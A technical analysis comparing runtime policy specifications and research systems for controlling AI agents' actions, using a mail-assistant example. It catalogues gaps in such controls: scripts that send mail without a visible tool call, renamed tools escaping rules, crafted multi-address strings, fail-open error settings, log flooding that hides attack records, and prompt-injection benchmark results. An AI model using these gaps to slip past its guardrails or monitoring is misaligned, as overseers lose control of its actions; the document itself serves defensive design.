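| Hook in a coding agent | The tool name and input that the agent reports, plus a path or address for its own file and fetch tools | Anything that the agent doesn't report |

A library inside the agent usually has the most information, but developers have to install it in every agent, and code that the agent runs may be able to tamper with it. A gateway or proxy runs where the agent can't tamper with it and works for agents whose code the company can't change, but it receives less information. A proxy can apply the rule about example.com only if the recipient appears in a part of the web request that it can read, and a proxy that can't decrypt the traffic can't read the body.

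Microsoft's adapters, which connect ACS to existing frameworks, have similar limits. In the *Agent Control Specification Python SDK*, the wrapper for MCP servers covers only tool calls. The wrapper for a LangChain runnable, a component that takes an input and returns an output, covers only the input and output points, so the developer has to wrap each tool separately. One adapter for LiteLLM, a proxy that forwards requests to many models, covers only the two model-call points.

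The same policy file can therefore give different protection in different deployments. Suppose the company attaches a rule that masks identity numbers to the output point and deploys the file with that LiteLLM adapter. The adapter never evaluates the output point, so the rule never runs. Microsoft tells users to put such masking at post_model_call instead. It also offers a second LiteLLM adapter that reaches the output point, but a security team can't tell from the policy file alone which adapter a deployment uses. The adapters do, however, block methods they don't support instead of letting calls through unchecked.

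Companies can check policies in several places, for example in a library for their own agents and a proxy for everything else. The code in each place then has to translate the agent's action into the decision point's format. The translation may drop an argument or change a number, and Shaw's tests found one such failure in a coding-agent hook.

### Effects that no tool call mentions

Suppose the mail assistant also has a tool for running shell commands. The model writes a short script that sends an email, then calls the tool to run the script. The tool-call check receives the command that starts the script. That command contains no recipient and may not mention email.

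*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in coding agents, where a script the agent wrote earlier can record changes in a repository without any tool call that names the operation. A check on tool calls covers what the agent asks for, but a running tool can start other programs, which can open files and network connections of their own. These programs have to go through the operating system to do so, and a check in its kernel can therefore cover every program the agent has started, directly or indirectly. None of the eight ACS points is in the kernel.

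A check in the operating system can observe processes, files and connections, but it can't recognize an employee's request or a customer complaint. In ActPlane, a rule that blocks the program git by name doesn't stop a custom program that does the same work, though the custom program's file and network activity remains visible. File contents are also outside ActPlane's scope. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that 38% required inspection of file contents and another 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. A kernel check of this kind could enforce the remaining policies, about 45% of the total.

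For the mail assistant, the operating system could detect that a script had opened a connection to a mail server, but it generally couldn't read the recipient, because mail programs normally encrypt the connection. The company could instead run the mail tool as a separate process and block the agent's other processes from reaching a mail server. The assistant would then have to send mail through send_email, where a rule can compare the recipient's domain with example.com.

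## What can a policy decide, and what must the software then do?

When the rule on send_email matches a recipient outside example.com, the decision point returns a word such as "deny", and the enforcement point must be built to do what that word requires. Every draft has a word for allowing a step and a word for blocking it. The drafts differ on what else a policy can decide, and sometimes the same word requires different actions in different drafts.

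### Six sets of decisions

APS, the Strands Agents framework and the copy of ACS in Microsoft's toolkit each have five decisions. The toolkit's older rule engine has four actions, according to Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), although "block" is another name for "deny". *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) also defines five decisions, for a specification that covers agents' actions but not their written replies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* is now developing that specification. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes three decisions for high-risk actions such as payments. It is an individual Internet-Draft that no IETF working group has adopted.

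| Effect | APS | ACS | Older toolkit engine | AARM | Strands | Schrock's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead unchanged | allow | allow | allow | ALLOW | proceed | allow |
| Go ahead, with a record or warning | audit | warn | audit | – | – | – |
| Go ahead with changed content | redact, transform | transform | – | MODIFY | transform | – |
| Wait for a person's approval | – | escalate | – | STEP_UP | confirm | allow_with_signoff |
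| Wait for more facts | – | – | – | DEFER | – | – |
| Return to the model with advice | – | – | – | – | guide | – |
| Block | deny | deny | deny, block | DENY | deny | deny |

Allow and deny translate between all six with little loss of meaning. The main difference is what may follow a denial. In Schrock's draft, a denial is final for that attempt, and human approval cannot override it. In Strands, the model receives the reason for the denial and can adjust, for example by trying the billing team's address.

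Approval doesn't carry over to APS, because APS has no decision for requesting it. Suppose the company's ACS policy escalates every email with an attachment to a manager. In APS, the policy's author has to choose between deny, which blocks the email for good, and audit, which sends it and keeps a record. Deny is the safe choice, and it is also the one used in Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), where the standard tool-call check denies any call that requires human approval. APS permits custom code as a policy, so a developer could write one that contacts the manager and waits. But the planned interface is designed for code that returns its decision directly, which is awkward when the manager isn't available to answer.

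Approvals also differ among the systems that have them. Strands can pause for human approval only before a tool call, so it has no equivalent for an ACS policy that escalates a final reply. Schrock requires a named person to approve the exact action, and each approval can be used only once. ACS leaves such guarantees to the approval system and the host.

AARM distinguishes waiting for a person from waiting for missing information. Its DEFER decision applies, for instance, when a rule refers to information that the session doesn't contain yet. The software must hold the action and any later action that depends on its result, and deny the deferred action when a time limit expires. If too many actions are already deferred, it must deny further ones. ACS has no such decision. In *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, Posta (2026) maps AARM's ideas onto the ACS verdicts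 and sends unclear cases to a human. This is safe, but a person must then handle cases that a program could have settled by looking up a missing label.

Changes to content translate fairly well. An APS redaction is an instruction to mask part of a field. An adapter can carry it out and pass the result to ACS as a transform. In the other direction, APS can accept the new text from ACS as a transform, but the record no longer shows that the change was a redaction. AARM's MODIFY changes only the parameters of an action, so it can't mask an identity number in a reply.

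The guide action in Strands is the hardest to replace. It cancels a step and gives the model advice for another try, such as adding a subject line to an email. The nearest substitute in other systems is a denial with a reason, which handles a fixable mistake like a missing subject line the same way as a forbidden action like emailing a prohibited recipient. Strands sets no limit on guide retries after a model response, so a badly written handler could keep the model rewriting its response indefinitely.

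### Fewer decisions, or decisions with conditions

Some designers prefer a much shorter list. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents' actions, has only PERMIT, DEFER and DENY, and an action may run only after PERMIT. *An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026) has only allow and deny. Short lists are easy to translate and hard to misread, but they can't express the company's two masking rules.

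Others separate the decision from the conditions attached to it, which they call obligations. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a policy returns a pair:

{allow, deny, modify, approve} × Ω

Here Ω is a set of obligations, which may be empty, and "approve" means that someone still has to approve the action. Agent Policy's *Policy Model* has the same structure but eight possible results, including "indeterminate" for cases the engine couldn't decide. It treats redaction as an obligation that can accompany a result, rather than as a result itself. Agent Policy requires the software to fulfil obligations before it executes, exports, displays or stores anything.

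Obligations are the better design when rules combine. For example, an email may need both a masked identity number and a manager's approval. With obligations, the policy returns "ask" and adds the masking as a condition. The June version of ACS came close to this with its redaction effects. In the toolkit's copy, transform and escalate are separate verdicts and a policy can return only one, so the policy writer must either choose between masking the number and asking the manager or split the work between two interception points.

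### What APS requires after each decision

The Agent Policy Specification's *Enforcement Contract* lists what the runtime (the software that applies the policies) must do with the payload (the prompt, tool call or reply being checked).

After **allow**, the runtime must forward the payload unchanged.

After **deny**, the software must not forward the payload. It must return an error with the policy's identifier, the interception point and a reason, and it should let the company configure a fallback response. It may omit the reason if the denial is security-sensitive. This exception seems justified, because Microsoft found that error messages in its toolkit included the pattern that had matched, which can help an attacker work around the rule. Other programs also had to search through English text to recognise a denial, so Microsoft introduced fixed categories of violation, which APS lacks.

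When a policy's decision is **redact**, the runtime must mask, remove or replace the content in the fields that the policy lists, and it must not expose the original downstream. Such a rule can easily miss sensitive content. An example in the Agent Policy Specification's *Policy Authoring* replaces anything shaped like a US social security number, but only if the reply also contains "SSN" or "social security". A reply that gives the number without either phrase is sent unmasked.

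After a **transform** decision, the runtime must apply the change, and the result must keep the original payload's structure. This prevents malformed tool calls but not harmful ones, because an address at example.net has the same structure as one at example.com. If auditing is on, the runtime must also record that a transformation took place. APS has no matching requirement for redact.

After an **audit** decision, the runtime must write a record before it forwards or denies the payload. The record must contain the decision, the full payload as it was before the decision, the policy's identifier, the interception point, the agent and session identifiers, and the time.

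A runtime can meet all these duties and still keep no record of an ordinary denial. Errico's AARM requires a signed receipt for every action, including denied ones, and Microsoft's older engine requires an audit entry for every decision. In APS, a policy may add audit to any other decision, but only policies written as program code have a field for it. The Rego interface and the simple YAML format return a single decision. A Rego author who wants to block an email and also log it therefore needs a separate audit policy, and it is unclear whether the runtime would run it.

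### Audit policies and the first denial

An APS runtime must evaluate the policies at an interception point in the order the company lists them. After the first denial, it must skip the remaining policies except audit policies, which it must always evaluate.

Suppose the company lists the recipient rule and then an attachment policy written in Rego. The attachment policy returns `audit` for emails with attachments and `allow` for all others. The model tries to send an attachment to example.net, and the recipient rule denies it. The runtime must then run the attachment policy if it counts as an audit policy, and must skip it otherwise. But the policy's decision depends on the email, so the runtime can learn it only by running the policy. The file that lists the policies doesn't identify audit policies either, because each entry contains only a type and a path or class name.

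The simple YAML rules avoid this problem because each has a fixed action that the runtime can read in advance. A runtime could run all the other policies and ignore any result it shouldn't have obtained. But that would break the ban on evaluating further policies, and it could have side effects, since APS lets policies written as code contact outside services.

Marking audit policies in the list would fix the draft. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by combining every matching rule so that none has to come first. In the paper's example, someone asks an agent to summarise an employee's contract. One rule allows the request, another requires scans for personal data and secrets, and a third adds an audit obligation.

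Microsoft's older engine has a more serious problem with audit rules. It sorts rules by priority, applies the first one that matches, and treats audit as permission. If the company gives the rule "audit every send_email call" priority 100 and the rule against outside recipients priority 50, the audit rule matches first, and the email to example.net is sent and logged.

### Masking and blocking the same number

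The order of policies also matters when one of them changes the text. Suppose the company attaches two policies to the APS output check. A masking policy replaces identity numbers, and a blocking policy denies any reply that contains one. The model writes a reply with an identity number in it.

| Order in the list | Blocking policy receives the masked text | Blocking policy receives the original text |
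|---|---|---|
| Masking, then blocking | The employee gets a masked reply | The runtime denies the reply |
| Blocking, then masking | Not possible, as masking hasn't run yet | The runtime denies the reply |

If the masking policy comes first, the result depends on when the runtime applies the change. The draft requires the runtime to apply it before forwarding the payload, which both versions in the top row do. The draft doesn't define "downstream", so it is unclear whether the word covers a later policy, which would then be barred from receiving the original. Two careful implementers could therefore build runtimes that treat the same reply differently, and no test vector for this pair of policies can have one correct result until the draft specifies whether a later policy counts as downstream.

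Other systems have settled this by passing the changed content to later checks. Strands Agents does so for its handlers, and the gateway that Posta describes does so for a chain of checks on MCP traffic. This suits the mail assistant, because the blocking policy can then catch numbers that the masking missed. It works less well for a rule that treats twenty identity numbers in one reply as a sign of theft, because the rule can't count numbers that have already been masked.

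In Microsoft's toolkit, the *Framework Adapter Contract* has every check in a chain examine the original request. A check may return rewritten arguments, but if all the checks allow the call, the chain returns a plain "allowed" without the rewritten arguments. Read literally, this means a check could remove an identity number from an email and the tool could still send the original.

A fixed ranking of decisions avoids much of the dependence on order. Adaptive's *Governance & observability*, the documentation of a commercial product, ranks decisions from strictest to least strict as deny, approval, redaction and allow, and the strictest decision applies. Under this ranking, the masking and blocking policies together always produce a denial, provided both examine the original text. A company that wants a masked reply would have to remove the blocking policy.

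Microsoft's older engine offers four ways to settle a conflict between rules. In its specification's example, a rule for one agent allows an action with priority 50, and a company-wide rule denies it with priority 10. The engine blocks the action if denials override. It allows the action if permissions override, if the most specific rule wins, or if the highest-priority rule wins, which is the default. The specification later states that a deny from any source blocks the action, but this is true only when denials override.

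ACS allows fewer such conflicts because each interception point takes only one policy. Whoever writes the policy has to resolve them inside it, where any reader can at least see the order of steps.

### When the check itself fails

If an APS policy fails to run, the runtime denies the step unless the company has set on_error to allow. Either way, it must log the failure and report an error that the caller can distinguish from a normal denial. ACS has no such setting, and any runtime error produces a deny verdict with a reason code that policies may not use. ACS applies no transform in that case.

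Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a short record of a design decision, argues for always denying a step when the policy check hits an error. Otherwise, an attacker who can cause an error, perhaps with malformed data or by exhausting the machine's memory, could switch off every rule. But a mistyped pattern or an unreachable server then stops legitimate work. Microsoft accepts this because staff notice blocked work and fix the fault quickly, whereas they may not notice an error that lets a step go ahead. This argument about noticing faults is weaker against APS, which requires a log entry and an error even when the step goes ahead, but the argument about attackers applies in full.

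Schrock takes the same view and also counts an unknown decision word as a failure. He would keep a class of actions out of the scheme if its availability matters more than safety. Errico forbids any fail-open mode that bypasses evaluation, so a product that offers APS's on_error setting arguably couldn't call itself AARM-compliant.

When a check fails with an error, letting the step through is easiest to justify if the check wasn't meant to protect anything. Strands Agents allows a different response to errors for each handler. Its documentation recommends "deny" for authorisation checks and "proceed" for a logging handler, because an agent needn't stop when a log server goes down. By default, an error ends the whole run. Posta's gateway blocks by default but has a fail-open option for each policy server.

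APS has one on_error setting for the whole set of policies. If a company wants its mail assistant to keep working when a tone-of-voice check breaks, it therefore has to accept that the assistant will also send email when a recipient rule breaks. A separate setting for each policy would avoid this trade-off, and Strands shows that it isn't hard to provide.

None of these specifications is designed to allow an action by default when a check ends in an error, but Microsoft's older engine may do so by accident. It can consult outside policy engines when none of its own rules match. One section of its specification requires it to skip any outside engine that reports an error and, if they all do, to apply the default action, which is to allow unless changed. Another section requires it to deny the action after any error in communicating with an outside engine. Microsoft marks both requirements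 as binding on every implementation.

Letting actions through is more common as a way to introduce new rules. PGXN's *ADR-003* (2026), a design record for a PostgreSQL database extension, sets new installations to log without blocking by default, and recommends switching to enforcement after a trial period. In this mode, the software runs the checks as usual but doesn't act on the results. The record's reason is that a strict new rule can disrupt many working agents at once. Schrock allows a similar "observe" mode but forbids presenting it as enforcement, and requires the record to keep the decision that the software would have enforced.

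Specifications also differ on what counts as a failure. If a rule refers to a missing fact, Microsoft's older engine must treat the condition as false and raise no error, so a ban can fail to apply without anyone noticing, as in Rego. AARM instead requires the software to defer the action, which is much safer, but an unreliable source of labels could then leave the mail assistant waiting all day.

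### What the log may contain

The APS audit record contains the full payload as it was before the decision. If the masking policy removes an identity number from a reply and an audit policy covers that reply, the employee receives the masked text, but anyone with access to the log can still read the number.

The problem is worse for card numbers, because the APS input check covers the whole conversation at every model call. If the agent keeps the employee's original message in its history, an audit policy on that check copies the card number into the log three times in one run of the mail assistant. The rule that the runtime must not expose unredacted content downstream may forbid this, depending on whether the log counts as downstream. If it does, the duties to redact and to audit contradict each other.

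By contrast, ACS by default leaves prompts, tool arguments, model output and personal data out of its telemetry, the events it sends to monitoring tools, according to the Agent Governance Toolkit. The telemetry includes the decision, the reason code, the policy's identifier and the time taken. An investigator can use it to establish that the recipient rule blocked a call at 10:14, but not which address the model had tried. To replay the decision, the company has to save the snapshot somewhere else.

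Neither default suits every reader of the log. A security analyst who suspects prompt injection needs the injected text, while an engineer who monitors response times doesn't need to see card numbers. Errico lists verbose logs as a way sensitive data leaks, yet in the same specification requires every receipt to include the action's parameters and the accumulated context. Microsoft is also inconsistent, since its older engine requires a snapshot of the full context in every audit entry.

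Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* offers a partial compromise. A log entry may contain a hash of a tool call's arguments, which is a fixed-length code computed from them. Someone who later produces the original email can then show that it matches the hash, without the log having to contain the email. But the hash field is optional, and the current version doesn't protect it against tampering. A hash can also reveal short secrets. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, so someone who knows the rest of the arguments can use a computer to try them all.

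The two projects also differ on what happens when the log fails. An APS runtime must write the audit record before it forwards anything, so a full disk stops every step that an audit policy covers. The on_error setting may not help, because it concerns failures of policy evaluation. Microsoft's specification does not allow logging to delay decisions. Its event queue holds 1,024 entries by default and discards the oldest when full. The agent keeps working, but an attacker who can generate enough harmless events might push out the record of the attack. The APS rule is preferable for payments, while Microsoft's is more practical for an assistant that mostly reads mail, as long as someone monitors the count of discarded events.

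### Whether a team can loosen the company's rules

Large organisations usually want a few rules for everyone and further rules for each team. Microsoft's older engine supports this with policy files in nested folders. A file in a team's folder inherits the rules from the folders above it and can replace a rule by reusing its name, but it can't replace a deny. In Microsoft's example, the company has a rule that denies a tool called delete_resource with priority 200. A development team reuses that rule's name for a rule that allows the tool with priority 300. The engine drops the team's rule, so the tool stays blocked.

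Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026) explains that if a team's file could override the company's, the team could cancel a company-wide ban with a few lines. Under this restriction, a team with a good reason for an exception has to ask whoever maintains the company's file, which may take weeks in a large company.

The protection has gaps, at least in the written specification:

- It depends on the rule's name. If the team calls its rule "dev-delete", the engine adds it to the list as a new rule. With priority 300 it comes before the company's deny, and under the default setting the first match wins.
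- A team's file can contain the line "inherit: false", which excludes every file above it, including the company's denials.
- The default action comes from the most specific file. If the company blocks everything it hasn't expressly allowed, a team can change that default to allow.

A company could close the gap involving names by choosing the setting that makes denials override, if the engine applies that setting to the merged list. To close the other two gaps, it would have to control who may edit the teams' files, or reject files that contain those lines.

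APS has no inheritance, but its evaluation rule gives some of the same protection. An allow never ends the evaluation, so a policy a team adds to the list can't cancel a denial by allowing the step. The team's policy can still change the text before the company's policy examines it, if the runtime passes on changed content. The company can prevent that by putting its own policies first. But the team must not be able to reorder the list or change on_error, which is in the same file.

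## In what language are the rules written, and do they carry over between systems?

APS and ACS mainly standardise a rule's context, its possible decisions and their enforcement, and let companies write the rule itself in an existing language such as Rego. APS also has its own small format in YAML, a common text format for settings.

There are good reasons for a standard to define only the contract and leave the choice of policy language open. Many companies already have Rego or Cedar policies and staff who can read them. The two languages also suit different rules, and researchers are still publishing new languages for agents, so a standard that required one now might require the wrong one.

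The argument for a common language is that a contract alone has the same weakness as the OWASP standard. A company that switches to a supplier with a different engine has to rewrite its rules, and the new versions may behave differently in odd cases such as a missing field. A standard could also require every product to support one language and leave the others optional, so companies would have at least one format they could rely on everywhere.

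### The mail rule in three languages

Assume that send_email has a recipient argument that holds one address. The company wants to deny every address that does not end in @example.com.

The YAML format of the Agent Policy Specification has five conditions. "Equals" matches one exact value, "contains" matches text that includes any of the listed fragments, "not_in" matches any value missing from a list, "greater_than" compares numbers, and "always" matches everything. The closest safe version of the rule is a list of approved addresses:

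```yaml
condition:
  field: arguments.recipient
  not_in: [billing@example.com, complaints@example.com]
action: deny
reason: Recipient is not on the approved list.
```

The first line opens the condition, the second names the field to examine, and the third makes the condition true for every address except the two listed. The action then blocks the call, and the reason is a note for people. This stops all outside mail, but also mail to any colleague who isn't on the list.

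No set of these conditions can express "ends with @example.com" exactly without listing every address at the company. Every fragment of a stranger's address, anna@example.co, also occurs in a colleague's address, anna@example.com, so any "contains" rule that denies the stranger also denies the colleague. An "equals" rule can deny only one such address at a time. A rule that allows addresses containing "@example.com" doesn't work either, because an allow in APS can't cancel another policy's denial, and the rule would also match outside addresses such as billing@example.com.attacker.net.

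The format also has no "and" for combining conditions, so the author can't limit the rule to send_email. It supports regular expressions (patterns for matching text) only in redactions, so an author could use one to rewrite outside addresses to a quarantine mailbox but not to deny the call. Adding an "ends_with" condition and a way to combine conditions would fix these problems. Without them, the company needs Rego or program code even for its simplest rule.

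In Rego, an APS policy for the same rule could be:

```rego
package aps.tool_call

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if input.tool_name != "send_email"

decision := "allow" if {
    input.tool_name == "send_email"
    endswith(input.arguments.recipient, "@example.com")
}
```

- The **package** line gives the policy the name that APS reserves for tool-call rules.
- The **default** line makes the decision "deny" unless a later rule changes it.
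- The next line allows every tool other than send_email.
- The last block allows the call if both lines inside the braces hold: the tool is send_email, and the recipient ends in @example.com. The closing brace ends the block.

Because the default is "deny", a call with no recipient stays blocked. The same file would not work in ACS, which also runs Rego but uses different field names.

Cedar describes each request as a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource (the target) and a context with any other facts. If the host puts the tool's arguments in the context, the rule could be:

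```cedar
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless {
    context has recipient &&
    context.recipient like "*@example.com"
};
```

The first line permits everything, which is needed because Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. The "forbid" line bans send_email for every principal and resource. The "unless" clause lifts the ban when a recipient is present and matches the pattern, in which the asterisk stands for any text. A forbid always overrides a permit in Cedar, so no other team can undo this ban by adding a permit.

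The check that a recipient is present is easy to forget. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any policy that ends in an error. Without the check, a call with no recipient would cause an error in the ban, so the engine would ignore the ban and the first line would permit the call. Cedar's validator catches this mistake if the company declares the field as optional.

The Rego and Cedar versions can both let mail through to an outside address if the mail tool accepts several addresses in one string. For example, "mallory@example.net, billing@example.com" passes both because it ends in the right domain.

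### What Cedar gives up and what Rego keeps

Cedar's designers left out general loops and side effects so that a program could translate policies into logical formulas for an SMT solver, which determines whether any values satisfy a formula (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). The translation is sound and complete, and the solver can always settle the question, so its answers cover every possible request, not just those someone thought to test.

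One example replaces a rule in a to-do list application with a version meant to be equivalent. The solver finds a request that the two versions treat differently, because the new one stops an intern from listing the task lists he owns. Such checks took 75.1 milliseconds on average. When the company acquires a second mail domain, the security team could use the same method to prove that the edited rule allows mail to that domain and nothing else that the old rule blocked.

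Cedar can't express the company's two masking rules. It can only allow or deny a request, and it has wildcards but no regular expressions for recognising a card number.

Rego can read nested data, go through a list of earlier tool calls and return any structure, including the list of redactions that APS requires. But Cutler and colleagues know of no earlier authorisation language with a translation as complete as Cedar's, so a team that edits a Rego policy has to rely more on tests. Rego's flexibility also allows rules in the same file to conflict. If one rule sets the decision to "redact" and another to "deny" for the same reply, the engine reports an error.

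Cedar was also 43 to 81 times faster than Rego in a comparison on three example applications, though most of the people who ran the comparison worked at Amazon, which created Cedar. Speed matters less for agents than for ordinary web services, because a call to a language model takes far longer than a policy check in either engine. Cedar seems the better choice for hard limits on tool calls, and Rego for rules that change content or need more facts.

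### Rules about what happened earlier

Suppose the company now lets the assistant write to customers, but bans outside mail once the assistant has read a confidential file. A standard APS rule can't express this, and an ACS rule depends on the host to list the earlier reads in the snapshot. Several research languages instead let rules refer directly to earlier actions, and their engines keep the record of those actions.

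Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use regular expressions over tool calls. A policy describes the sequences that an agent may follow, and the engine denies any call that fits none of them. In Sapien's notation, the new mail rule could be:

```
(read_file(path=PREDICATE(is_public)) + send_email)* .
(read_file + send_email(recipient=PREDICATE(is_internal)))*
```

The plus sign means "either", the asterisk "any number of times", and the dot "followed by". Each PREDICATE is a small Python function that checks an argument. In the first phase, the agent may read public files and write to anyone. It may read a confidential file only in the second phase, when all mail must stay inside the company. Sapien can also store a tool's result and compare later arguments with it, for example to allow a refund only for an amount that appears in the account history.

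Sapien uses a language model to write a new policy for each task instead of relying on fixed company rules. The model works from the user's request and the tools' documentation, and has no access to any text an attacker could have planted. Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies on the benchmarks AgentDojo (97 short assistant tasks) and Toolathlon (108 longer ones). They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that reached the attacker's goal.

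On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93 to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a plain list of allowed tools ruled out 83 to 87%. On the full Toolathlon set, tested with one model, the policies ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the list ruled out 32%. With a policy, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. The larger drawback was the time needed to write a policy, which was 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task. Most of the remaining attacks worked through the content of a message or file, which a fixed comparison cannot evaluate.

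FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, follows where information went. It records messages, tool calls and results as a graph in which each event points back to the events that may have influenced it. Its policies are in Datalog, a logic language whose rules can refer to themselves:

```
Secret(e) :- ConfidentialRead(e).
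Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)   :- OutsideMail(a), Secret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". The first rule marks the reading of a confidential file as secret, and the second passes the mark to anything that depends on a marked event, through any number of steps. The third denies mail to outside addresses if it carries the mark. If two agents work together and only one has received material from the file, the other can still write to customers. Within one agent, FORGE assumes that each model response depends on everything in the prompt, so "depends on" usually means "comes after" in practice.

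In a small test with five trials, an agent with only a warning in its prompt sent top-secret data to an attacker every time. With FORGE it never did, and it still completed the harmless task in all five trials. The AgentDojo results show what such protection can cost. Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent five times through the 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, with a built-in defence that repeats the user's request:

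| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Tool list chosen by a model | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, with rules on where arguments came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, with strict information-flow labels | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Switching from the tool list to FORGE's own rules stopped about two more attacks per hundred, but agents completed about eleven fewer ordinary tasks per hundred. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a payments agent, but hardly for one that drafts internal summaries.

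Enforcing rules can also raise task success. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with long written policies, FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The rules in these tasks described the correct way to do the job, so denying an action could steer the agent back to it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, offer six ready-made templates for common time-related rules, such as "never", "only after" and "must be followed by". The template "until" fits the mail rule:

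```
until(confidential_read, manager_approval, outside_mail)
```

After an agent reads confidential data, VIGIL treats outside mail as a violation until a manager gives approval. This version is the easiest of the three to read.

Li and colleagues built VIGIL for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. They tested it on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule in the skill's documentation. VIGIL found 69 of the 72 and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 clean runs. Progent, which checks one call at a time, found 40 and raised 47 false alarms. A language model that read the whole run found 48 and raised 5 false alarms. On recorded AgentDojo runs, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and the language model performed about equally well. History-dependent rules are therefore worth their complexity mainly where the company's rules concern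 the order of actions.

A ban that depends on an agent's earlier actions can also keep the agent from finishing its task. If the assistant reads the confidential file before replying to the customer, it can no longer send the reply. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan and checking it against the rules before the first tool call. On 207 tasks with four models, no run violated the formal rules, while the best alternatives reached 93% compliance. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. People had to check the formal rules by hand first, and the compliance figure covers only what those rules express.

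### Duties as well as bans

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies also need to express duties. Deontic logic is the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required. The paper's prototype, AgenticRei, has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which waive obligations. A company could permit an agent to send outside mail after a manager approves, require it to file a copy within an hour, and waive that requirement for newsletters. The company could also state which of two conflicting rules has priority.

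The prototype records each obligation with its deadline and raises an alarm if nobody fulfils it, but leaves the agent to carry it out. It also evaluates one action at a time, so a rule about earlier reads would still depend on facts from the host.

Joshi and colleagues support their case with worked examples and preliminary timings of under 10 milliseconds per decision, but no benchmark. They are right that Rego and Cedar have no built-in obligations. The gap is narrower for Rego, because a Rego policy can return an obligation as part of its result. Rego still lacks software to track the obligation afterwards, but a specification could require such software for any rule language.

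### Translating into a rule language

Few managers will write Datalog, so several projects generate formal rules from something easier to write. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from a written policy. A language model extracts candidate rules from the policy five times, choosing conditions from a fixed list. Ordinary code checks the rules and keeps those that a majority of the attempts produced. The resulting gate makes each decision in microseconds without calling a model.

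The checks found structural defects in 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the τ²-bench airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop. In one case, the model turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool before authentication, including the two that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that rule. After repairs, votes and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained.

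With these rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Task success did not fall in either. But the structural checks can't detect a rule with the wrong meaning. In a trial on a telecoms policy, NOMOS produced a rule that refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. Any company with old logs could do the same before switching on a new rule.

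*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform for running agents on protected cloud hardware, which has a small policy language that it compiles to Rego. Policies can set conditions on the server an agent contacts, the function it calls, the arguments, the number of calls so far and the user's consent. The same conditions apply to MCP tools and to messages between agents. In tests, five kinds of attack succeeded 90 to 100% of the time without policies and never with them, although one defence relied on the user to refuse. The researchers wrote each policy with its attack in mind, so the result shows that the language can express these defences but doesn't show whether a typical customer would write them.

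Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time a model request takes. Omega's approach could also suit APS, which could keep a short, readable format for common rules and define each condition by its translation into Rego. The translation would determine the result in unusual cases, such as missing fields.

### One tool, two names

Suppose the company moves the assistant to a platform where the mail tool is called gmail.send and takes three lists of addresses (to, cc and bcc) instead of a recipient argument. The Rego rule above allows every tool other than send_email, so it lets the assistant use gmail.send to email anyone. The Cedar ban doesn't apply to the new name, so the first line of the Cedar policy permits the call too, and neither engine reports an error.

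Wrong argument names have already caused failures in research systems. In one case from Sapien, the model that wrote the policy misnamed a parameter, which left the real one unrestricted. In NOMOS, a rule that checked an argument called `recipient` never took effect on a Slack tool that used a different name, and 15 of 105 attacks got through. An automatic repair replaced it with a broader rule covering any kind of target. This stopped all 15 attacks but reduced completed ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. The repair identified the argument as a target but had no information about which targets were legitimate.

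A shared vocabulary would let the rule refer to "send a message" and "recipients" on every platform. VIGIL similarly converts a shell command and a call to a dedicated file tool into the same "read a file" event. When Li and colleagues removed the part of this step that identifies arguments, the share of violations VIGIL found fell by 32 percentage points. Its catalogue covers common command-line programs, but someone would have to write entries for the thousands of tools that businesses connect to agents.

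Risk labels need less agreement. A company can label both mail tools "outbound message" in ACS's tool catalogue and write its rule for the label. AgenticRei goes further by arranging labels in a hierarchy, so that a ban on reading health data automatically covers a new type of genetic test record once someone files it under health data. A label on the tool is enough for a rule such as "no outbound messages without approval". It isn't enough for the recipient rule, which also has to find the addresses:

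| What the rule needs | send_email | gmail.send |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of tool | Outbound message | Outbound message |
| Where the recipients are | recipient | to, cc and bcc |
| Form of the value | One address | Lists of addresses |

Neither APS nor ACS defines a common format for such a table. One would be useful because the company could keep its rule unchanged and review only a few lines for each new tool.

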